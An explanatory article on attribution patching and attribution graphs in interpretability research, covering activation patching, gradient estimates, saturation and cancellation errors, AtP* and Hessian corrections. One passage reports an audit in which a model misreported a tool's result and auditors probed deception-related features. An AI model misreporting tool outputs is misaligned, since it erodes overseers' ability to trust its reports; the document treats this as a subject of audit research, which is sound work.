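# Linear attribution approximations and pruning thresholds in attribution graphs

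## Background: finding which internal parts of a model caused an output

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of the work starts from a single output. For example, a language model might complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John", and a researcher wants to know which of the model's internal values produced that choice. An attribution graph is one way to show the answer, as a diagram of the internal features active on one prompt, with weighted arrows showing how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.

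The direct way to find out whether an internal value affects a model's output is to change the value and run the model again. Doing this for every value in a large model takes too much computation, so researchers estimate some effects, simplify parts of the model and discard most of what remains. Understanding the errors these shortcuts introduce requires understanding the experiment they replace, which in turn requires knowing the parts of the model.

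### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. Each layer in the model's stack then adds something to the vector at every token position. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, so one can split the vector that a layer receives into separate contributions from earlier parts of the model.

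A layer has two halves. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$. The head computes it by comparing a "query" vector at $i$ with a "key" vector at $j$, then applying the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head therefore has two separable parts, a query-key (QK) circuit that determines where it attends and an output-value (OV) circuit that determines what it copies from there. When the weights $A_{ij}$ are fixed, the output is a linear function of $x$, because all of the head's nonlinearity is in the QK circuit.

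The second half of the layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Before each half, a normalization step rescales the incoming vector to a standard size by dividing it by a quantity that depends on the vector. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at the last position once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to get logits, one score for every token that could come next. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

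### Features and transcoders

Most neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because they are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron activates on many unrelated concepts. This is usually explained by superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned directions in the model's activations. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often recognise what makes a feature activate. The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector from a few active features.

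A sparse autoencoder can show which concepts are present before an MLP and which are present after it. It can't easily show how the MLP got from one to the other, because each feature is a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by training a substitute for the MLP itself. Their transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

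$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $z$ lists the activations of the features, which usually far outnumber the dimensions of $x$. Training penalises the squared distance between $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ and the real MLP output, and also the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which is scaled by that activation and added to the output. The direct contribution of one feature to a feature in a later layer, at the same token, is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, and only the activation depends on the prompt. Transcoder features also seemed no harder to interpret than sparse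 autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on the model Pythia-410M, the three researchers judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

Attribution graphs mostly use a later design, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The modified model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, after easy cases were removed. That is impressive for such a substitute, but any method built on it still has to deal with a lot of error.

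### Activation patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John got to the party, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification. Its main metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

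To find the parts responsible by activation patching, a researcher needs a second prompt. The original sentence is the clean input. For the corrupted input, change the giver, so that the second clause reads "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". Run the model on the corrupted input and store its internal values. Run it on the clean input and note the logit difference. Then run it on the clean input again, but overwrite one internal value (say, the output of one attention head) with the stored value from the corrupted run, and let everything downstream recompute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of patching a component $n$ as

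$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corrupted}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the metric, and $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ marks a value that the experimenter imposes. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean input and 1.5 after patching some head. The effect is −2, and the head's output evidently carried a good part of what distinguishes the two sentences. If the logit difference stays at 3.5, then either the head's output was much the same on both inputs, or nothing downstream depended on the difference, or some other component made up for the change. In practice researchers average over many pairs of prompts.

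The choice of corrupted input determines what the experiment can find, because patching only detects components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. A head that encodes "the next word is a name" has about the same output on both sentences, so patching it has little effect, however important the head is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the options for this task. Changing the giver from John to Mary changes both the correct name and its position in the first clause. Also reversing the order of the names in that clause changes the correct name but not its position, so patching no longer picks out heads that track position. Using a third name, so that no name occurs twice, exposes the heads that detect the repetition.

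Ablation is the older and simpler technique. It removes a component by setting its output to zero, or to an average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues used averages because they found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average value as a constant offset. A component's output may carry several kinds of information, and both versions of ablation disrupt them together. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the internal values reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a value can spoil the answer by removing any of this information, whereas patching in a value from the prompt "The Louvre is in" changes only the information about the landmark.

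Patching with a well-matched prompt also keeps the model closer to the range of values it produces on ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared corrupting prompts by swapping words with corrupting them by adding random noise to the embeddings. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping words did. In the name task, noise made one head that earlier work had found helpful look harmful. They suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms and recommend swapping words.

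Activation patching is the usual reference standard for faster methods because it runs the real network, with all its nonlinearities, rather than an approximation. The two clean runs differ only in what was patched, so the patch caused any change in the output. Kramár and colleagues, for example, rank components by their true patching effect and count a false negative when a fast method ranks a high-effect component near the bottom.

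This standard has known gaps, though. The formula above patches corrupted values into the clean run, which tests whether a component is necessary. Zhang and Nanda patch clean values into the corrupted run, which tests whether it is sufficient, and the two tests can disagree. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one achieves nothing. If A or B alone is enough, corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring one recovers the output. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads copy the right name to the output only when the usual heads are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which such compensation restored about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so patching would show only the remaining 0.3. More generally, patching one site at a time can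 miss interactions between sites, so a fast method can agree perfectly with single-site patching and still miss a cause. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) contains exact results for idealised cases. With purely linear connections (plus a constant), single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of a class of cubic interactions between two sites, and with five sites the figure is 71.4%.

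### Why researchers take shortcuts

Patching a component takes one forward pass, i.e. one full run of the model, for each pair of prompts. This is easy for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each of them separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes (one neuron at one position) for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Even at an optimistic thousand runs per second, patching them all would take about a month for a single pair of prompts. Measuring the connections between components takes still more runs, because there are many more pairs of components than components.

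Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the patching effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as each internal value changes. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Nanda estimated that it reduces the computation for the GPT-2 XL example by a factor of about 30,000. Nanda suggested using the estimates to make a shortlist of components and then patching the top candidates properly. Wrongly leaving a component off the shortlist is a much more serious mistake than wrongly including one, because the omitted component is never tested, while the extra one wastes only a single forward pass.

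Attribution graphs also use gradients, but they describe a single prompt, whereas attribution patching compares two prompts to estimate how a swap would change the final output. Each arrow in the graph gives one node's direct contribution to another inside a rebuilt version of the model, in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the output logits, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, give the example of the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In the small Google model Gemma-2 2B, the graph has a path from Dallas through features for Texas to features that promote the word "Austin", as well as shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin.

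These methods make three approximations that intervening on the model does not. First, they use a gradient in place of a real change in a value. Second, they freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on the prompt, which makes the graph's arrows linear but leaves out why the model attended where it did. Third, they prune the nodes and arrows with little measured influence on the output, since even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of arrows. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

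### What investigators use the results for

Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses that researchers should test by intervening on the model. They also stress that a graph records one execution, so it can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The method has spread quickly, and by the time of their review users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia.

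Developers have begun to use attribution to audit their models' behaviour. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied a related method to the features behind harmful answers. It is unclear how much interpretability tools add to an audit. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic tested whether tools like those in its own evaluations help predict which feature of a prompt drives a behaviour, and reported negative results. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

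An attribution graph is supposed to supply a causal link, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case where one changed the auditors' interpretation. They had given the model a maths problem and a tool that returned a wrong answer, 492 instead of 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. A first analysis found features related to deception, so the auditors investigated whether the model was misreporting on purpose. Based on the graph, the likely explanation was that the model had already computed 491 while processing the question, and attention to that earlier result outweighed attention to the tool's output. Deception-related features did activate after the model had written 491, so the case isn't wholly innocent. But if the graph had been missing the path from the earlier computation, the auditors would have had only the deception features and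 no competing explanation.

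## Attribution patching: how a gradient can miss a large effect

Attribution patching predicts the result of an activation patch from the slope of the metric at the unpatched value. Nanda proposed it for language models, though Kramár and colleagues note that engineers had earlier used similar formulas to choose which parts of a network to delete. Nanda writes the formula for patching clean values into the corrupted run. The version below patches corrupted values into the clean run, to match the earlier definition of $I(n)$.

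Let $F_n(v)$ be the metric when an experimenter forces component $n$ to the value $v$ in the clean run and lets everything downstream recompute. Forcing $n$ to its own clean value changes nothing, so the true patching effect is a difference between two values of this function:

$$I(n) = F_n\big(n(x_{\text{corrupted}})\big) - F_n\big(n(x_{\text{clean}})\big).$$

A Taylor expansion writes a smooth function near a point as its value there, plus its slope times the distance moved, plus terms in the square and higher powers of the distance. Dropping everything after the slope gives the attribution patching estimate:

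$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x_{\text{clean}})} .$$

Suppose a component's output consists of two numbers, the corrupted prompt changes them by 0.5 and −1, and the gradient is 2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The estimate is then 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. If $F_n$ is a straight line between the clean and corrupted values, the estimate is exact. If it bends, the error is the gap at the corrupted value between the curve and its tangent from the clean value.

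### One gradient for every component

The estimate takes three passes. A forward pass on the clean input gives every component's clean value, a forward pass on the corrupted input gives the corrupted values, and a backward pass from the clean metric gives the gradients. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the output towards the input, computing each layer's gradient from that of the layer after it, so one pass gives the gradient for every component. Each component's estimate then requires only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, however many components there are.

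The gradient for a component adds up every route by which that component affects the output, whether directly or through later heads and MLPs. Nanda notes that an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and that a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers can't be added like this, because a head in layer 7 may act partly through a head in layer 8, and summing the two scores would count that route twice.

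A component may raise the metric on some prompt pairs and lower it on others, so its estimated effects can cancel when averaged, even if it matters on every pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging.

### Scoring the connections between components

A component's score does not show which later components carry its effect. A researcher can test this by patching an edge, the connection from one component $u$ to a later component $v$. The patch changes only the input that $v$ receives from $u$, while every other component still receives the clean output of $u$. The change in $v$ then spreads through the rest of the model. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each later head has separate query, key and value inputs, so there are 28,512 edges between heads alone, and activation patching needs a run for each one.

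Nanda's post also describes how to estimate these effects with gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned the idea into an algorithm called edge attribution patching. The score for an edge is

$$\hat I(u \to v) = \big(u(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - u(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}}))}{\partial v_{\text{in}}},$$

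where $u(x)$ is the vector that $u$ adds to the residual stream and $v_{\text{in}}$ is the input that $v$ reads from it. This still needs only one backward pass, because $v_{\text{in}}$ is a sum of the outputs of all earlier components. A small vector has the same effect on $v$ whichever edge it arrives by, so one gradient serves all the edges into $v$. The first factor depends only on $u$ and the second only on $v$, and scoring an edge takes one dot product. The algorithm then sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$ as the circuit. Its scores still compare two prompts, unlike the edge weights in an attribution graph.

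Syed and colleagues compared their algorithm, edge attribution patching, with ACDC, an earlier automated search that removes edges one at a time by activation patching. They used three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand. Their algorithm recovered the known circuit better on the name task and on a task about comparing numbers, while ACDC did better on a task about Python documentation strings. It's surprising that an approximation beat a search that uses real interventions. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with hand-made circuits is an imperfect test. A method can also rank most edges usefully while being badly wrong about a few.

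### Saturation

The first way to be badly wrong is for the clean value to sit where the curve is flat. Attention weights are the clearest case. Take one query position and change the key at one other position, so that only one attention score changes. If the score is $s$ and the exponentials of the other scores sum to $C$, the softmax gives a weight of $e^s/(e^s + C)$. Measuring the score relative to $\log C$ turns this into the sigmoid function,

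$$a = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{da}{ds} = a(1-a).$$

The slope is largest when the weight is one half, and almost zero when the weight is near 0 or 1. If the score is 6 on the clean input and the patch moves it to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by the move of −8 predicts a change of −0.02. If the logit difference falls by 3 for each unit of attention lost, the patch lowers it by 2.6, but attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.06.

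| Clean score | Score after patching | Actual change in weight | Change predicted from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 6 | −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| −2 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The second and third rows have the same two endpoints. Swapping which prompt counts as clean turns an estimate that is wrong by a factor of about 45 into one that is nearly right. An estimate can therefore be accurate despite a large activation difference, if the slope at the starting point is close to the average slope between the endpoints.

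Weights near zero cause the same problem as weights near one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight $a$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/a)$. For a weight of 0.001, that is a rise of about 6.9, which brings the weight to about 0.5, while the slope predicts that the weight will increase by only 0.007. If a patch leaves the score in the flat region, the attention barely changes and the gradient's tiny estimate is correct. The gradient misses a large effect only when the patch moves the score from a flat region into a steep one.

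Sometimes the gradient is close to zero at both the clean and corrupted endpoints, and then swapping the prompts doesn't help. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) gradually moved the value of one edge in the name task from clean to corrupted and measured the gradient along the way. The gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. All the sensitivity was in between, so the gradient at either endpoint missed it.

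Flat regions also occur outside attention. Nanda lists the negative tail of a neuron's activation function, where the output barely responds to the input, and the log probability of a token that the model already predicts with near certainty. The metric itself can also be flat at the clean run. The original version of ACDC recommended the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the clean ones. It is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the clean run is its minimum. Syed and colleagues point out that all gradients are zero there, so every component would get a score of zero. They used task metrics such as the logit difference instead.

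Normalization can also make the gradient miss a large effect. Suppose a toy model only rescales its residual stream to length one, and a patch turns the vector (1, 0) into (−1, 0). The patch reverses the output, but the gradient predicts no change, because a small step along the vector alters only its length, which rescaling removes. Nanda had expected the gradient to predict the effects of patching the whole residual stream near the last layer almost perfectly, but found that normalization ruined the estimates. One remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues found that, in the same toy model, this generally helps when the clean and corrupted vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, but often makes the estimates worse when they are close. A single head or neuron usually contributes a small part of the residual stream, so the problem mostly affects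 patches of whole streams or layers.

To see how often saturation matters in practice, Kramár and colleagues studied Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model. Their clean prompt names Barcelona and leaves the model to fill in Spain, while the corrupted prompt uses Beijing and China. They patched the queries, keys, values and outputs of the attention heads at each position, then compared the ranking by true effect with the ranking from attribution patching. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many components with large effects, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these also changed an attention weight a great deal, as one would expect if saturation was the cause.

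### Cancellation

An estimate can also go wrong when no part of it is far off. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 on the metric, through the residual stream to the output, and an indirect effect of −0.80, because a later layer reads the component's output and partly counteracts it. The total effect is 0.20. The direct route is nearly linear, so the gradient gets it right. The indirect route passes through more nonlinear steps, and suppose the gradient estimates it as −0.98. The estimated total is then

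$$1.00 - 0.98 = 0.02,$$

a tenth of the true effect. The indirect estimate was off by less than a quarter. Because the backward pass delivers only the sum, nothing in the result reveals that two large numbers lie behind it. A component with no connection to the behaviour could easily have the same score of 0.02.

The same error in the other direction, an indirect estimate of −0.62, would give a total of 0.38 and do little harm. An error hides a component through cancellation only if it brings the two terms closer to balance, and that depends on the details of the prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that these failures tend to be specific to particular prompt pairs. A component hidden on one pair often shows up on others, so averaging over many pairs removes part of the problem. Averaging helps less with saturation, because a head that attends almost entirely to one token on every clean prompt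 will be in the flat region every time.

### The two repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues propose AtP\*, a version of attribution patching with one fix for each failure. The fix for saturation applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax. Ordinary attribution patching uses a linear approximation for the entire rest of the model, whereas AtP\* computes the softmax exactly and approximates only what comes after it.

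For a query, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the queries.
2. Run it on the clean input and store the keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the attention weights that a real patch would produce.
4. Subtract the clean weights from these.
5. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights, and sum.

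In the example above, the third step gives the true weight of 0.119, and the estimated effect rises from 0.06 to 0.88 × 3, or about 2.6. The estimate is still linear from the attention weights onwards, so a nonlinearity further downstream can make it inaccurate.

Keys take more work because every later position may attend to a given key, so the method has to find the change in attention at each of those positions and add up the estimated effects. Recomputing a full softmax for every key and query would take a number of operations proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this because changing one key changes only one score for each query. The log-odds of the corresponding weight, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, shift by exactly the change in the score, and the other weights keep their proportions to one another. In the example, log-odds of 6 plus a change of −8 gives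 −2, and the new weight is the sigmoid of −2. The repair for all queries and keys together then takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The repair for cancellation, called GradDrop, separates routes that the backward pass would otherwise add together. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting to zero the gradient that flows through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value, so the estimate leaves out every route through that layer. If $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped and the model has $L$ layers, the final score on one prompt pair is

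$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big| .$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the layer that contains $n$ removes all of its effect, and that term contributes nothing.

The earlier component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an estimated indirect effect of −0.98. If the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through the ninth, dropping the ninth layer leaves an estimate of 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves 0.02. The score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.02)/11, or about 0.11. This is below the true 0.20 but more than five times the original estimate, and may well be enough to put the component on a shortlist. A component with a purely direct effect of 0.20 would keep its score of 0.20. One weakness is that the single informative term gets diluted in a deep model. With 36 layers, the same component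 would score about 0.05.

To check whether cancellation caused the errors GradDrop corrected, Kramár and colleagues computed the ratio of a component's direct effect to its total effect. This ratio is 5 for the made-up component above. In Pythia-12B, on the Barcelona prompt, it was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the three most significant neurons that GradDrop recovered. The median was 0 over all neurons and 0.77 over those with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the cancellation explanation, since later layers must have counteracted most of the direct effect (or more than all of it). The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel. Its effects along two indirect routes through different layers may have cancelled each other. GradDrop can also expose this kind of cancellation, but the ratio is not evidence that it happened.

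Among the attention components on this prompt pair, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop never increased the number of false negatives in the experiments, but it needs $L$ backward passes, or about half that if intermediate results are reused. Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs for a single prompt pair. For a distribution of prompts, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and no repair for neurons. They leave GradDrop out of edge attribution patching because routes that cancel usually appear there as separate edges with opposite signs. They adapt the softmax repair to neurons at the end of an edge by estimating the neuron's input linearly, applying the real activation function, and then multiplying by the gradient.

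All of this concerns patching corrupted values into clean runs. AtP\* did noticeably worse on the name task when the researchers patched clean values into corrupted runs, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

Later tests suggest the repairs leave much of the error uncorrected. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) used AtP\* to choose which neurons of Gemma-2-9B to patch. The remaining error on the name task was 1.286%, against 1.292% with the plain estimates. This mainly tests GradDrop, because neurons don't feed directly into a softmax as queries and keys do. It also measures average error, whereas GradDrop is meant to recover a few hidden components. But in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) also argue that most of the error arises too far downstream for local repairs to correct.

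### Overestimates

Gradients can also make a component look far too important. In the last row of the table, the clean score is 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, and the patch raises it to 6. At that slope, the attention weight would rise by 1.50 to 2, but an attention weight can't exceed 1. This is the reverse of saturation, because the sigmoid is steep at the clean score and flat at the patched score.

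Syed and colleagues found real cases in the small model they used for the documentation task. The worst was an edge into the key input of one head in layer 1. Corrupting this edge slightly increased the logit difference, and attribution patching predicted a much larger increase. To see why, they moved the edge's value from clean to corrupted in small steps,

$$e(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,e_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, e_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

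and measured the metric at each step. The result was a concave curve, which climbs quickly near $\lambda = 0$ and then bends downwards. The tangent at the start keeps on climbing. Two other edges with large overestimates had curves of the same kind, and all three edges started at the embeddings.

They think a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input. The model normally receives the embedding of a single word, not a mixture that is nine-tenths "John" and one-tenth "Mary", and its response to such a mixture may have little to do with either word. Activation patching replaces one embedding entirely with the other, so it never creates a mixture. Attribution patching doesn't run the model on a mixture either, but it uses the gradient to measure how the output would respond to an infinitesimal step towards one, then extrapolates that response over the whole distance between the two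 embeddings.

Backup heads are another source of overestimates. When an earlier head is patched, they can compensate so fully that the patch has almost no effect. They do this through nonlinear changes in attention, which a gradient at the clean value may not capture properly. Nanda observed that attribution patching can then flag the earlier head as important, and considered this partly an advantage. The score is useful for finding the heads the model normally relies on, but it overestimates the effect of patching the earlier head.

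### The cost of a missed component

How much these errors matter depends on how the scores are used. Kramár and colleagues patch the components one at a time in order of estimated effect, a step they call verification. An overestimate wastes one forward pass. But if the component with the third-largest true effect is underestimated and ranked 20,000th, reaching it takes 20,000 forward passes, and stopping after the first thousand would miss it.

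For this reason they judge a method by the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the $K$ components with the largest true effects, including the compute used for the estimates. One badly ranked component can account for most of this number even if the other estimates are excellent. On Pythia-12B, lowering the target from all of the top components to 90% of them shows that the remaining false negatives of AtP\* are a small minority. They would barely affect an average error over all components.

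Overestimates can also do harm, because enough of them can push a real cause so far down the ranking that the verification budget runs out before reaching it. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues wanted GradDrop's scores to stay close to the originals in most cases. The argument for tolerating overestimates also assumes that verification happens. Edge attribution patching on its own puts the top $k$ edges into the circuit without checking them, so an overestimated edge stays in and takes the place of another. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges their method had kept improved the result, since ACDC patches each remaining edge and can discard those with no effect, though it can't restore edges that the first step removed.

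## How large the gradient error is, and what reduces it

In 2023, Syed and colleagues plotted the estimated effects of edges against their true effects, using the small model from their documentation task. The estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. Both numbers come from one small model and include the few large overestimates described above, so they are weak evidence about larger models. Later work has measured the error across many models, identified much of its cause, and proposed several ways to reduce it.

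### Splitting the error in two

Let $\delta = n(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})$ be the change that a patch makes to component $n$. Zhang and Wang continue the Taylor expansion by one more term and write the error as

$$I(n) - \hat I(n) = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{L_3}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3 .$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's value, taken at the clean value. It describes how the gradient changes, and $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ is the curvature in the direction of the patch. The remainder $\Phi$ depends on how much the Hessian changes between the clean and corrupted values, and the constant $L_3$ bounds the rate of that change. For small patches, the Hessian term accounts for most of the error because it shrinks with the square of the patch's size, while the remainder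 shrinks with the cube.

Computing this term takes two backward passes and doesn't require building the full Hessian. The first pass gives the gradient. The second differentiates the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$, which gives the vector $H\delta$. Adding $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the attribution patching estimate gives what Zhang and Wang call the HVP (Hessian-vector product) correction.

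In the earlier attention example, a patch moved an attention score from 6 to −2. The weight fell by 0.88, but the slope predicted a fall of 0.02. The second derivative of the sigmoid at 6 is about −0.0025, so the Hessian term is ½ × 64 × (−0.0025), or −0.08, and the corrected prediction is a fall of 0.10. The corrected prediction is five times the original but still far too small, because the Hessian at a flat point, like the slope, gives little information about a steep region further along.

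For large patches, Zhang and Wang therefore split the move into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and Hessian at the start of each, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. In the example, five steps of −1.6 give a predicted fall of 0.92, compared with a true fall of 0.88.

Zhang and Wang's most useful finding is that most of the curvature arises in later layers, as they respond to the changed value, rather than in the neuron's own activation function. In three models, the curvature of the whole path from the neuron's input to the metric was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the activation function, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

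This helps explain why a repair at the component itself, like the exact softmax in AtP\*, leaves so much error. In a comparison on Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the median error for neurons only from 35.2% to 33.8%, while the HVP correction reduced it to 11.7%. AtP\* helped more with attention heads, reducing the median error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while HVP reduced it to 1.0%. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP\*, and their description of GradDrop differs from that of Kramár and colleagues, so these results may not hold for the original.

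### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang tested fourteen combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were the name task, factual recall, and a "years" task with prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17", where the model should predict a later year. They corrupted prompts by swapping names in the name task and by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one in the other two. The metric was the log probability of the correct next token.

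Their main measure is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. On this measure, attribution patching's error ranged from 7% to 69%. The table gives eight of the fourteen cases, with all errors in percent.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
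|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

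The correction works very well on names in most models but hardly at all on facts. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82% of the error for names but only 8% for facts. A single step made the error much worse in only one case, Pythia-410M on the name task, where the error more than doubled because the patches are too large for an expansion around the clean value.

Curvature may not cause all of the remaining error. Integrated gradients, explained below, should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. On Pythia-410M with names, though, 35 steps left an error of 18.5%, slightly more than ten steps did. Something else probably contributes, so the high figures for factual recall may overstate the error due to the gradient. The random replacement token may also matter. In a separate test with matched factual prompts, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, Zhang and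 Wang found that one HVP step reduced the average error over all heads by 54% on GPT-2 small and 59% on Pythia-410M.

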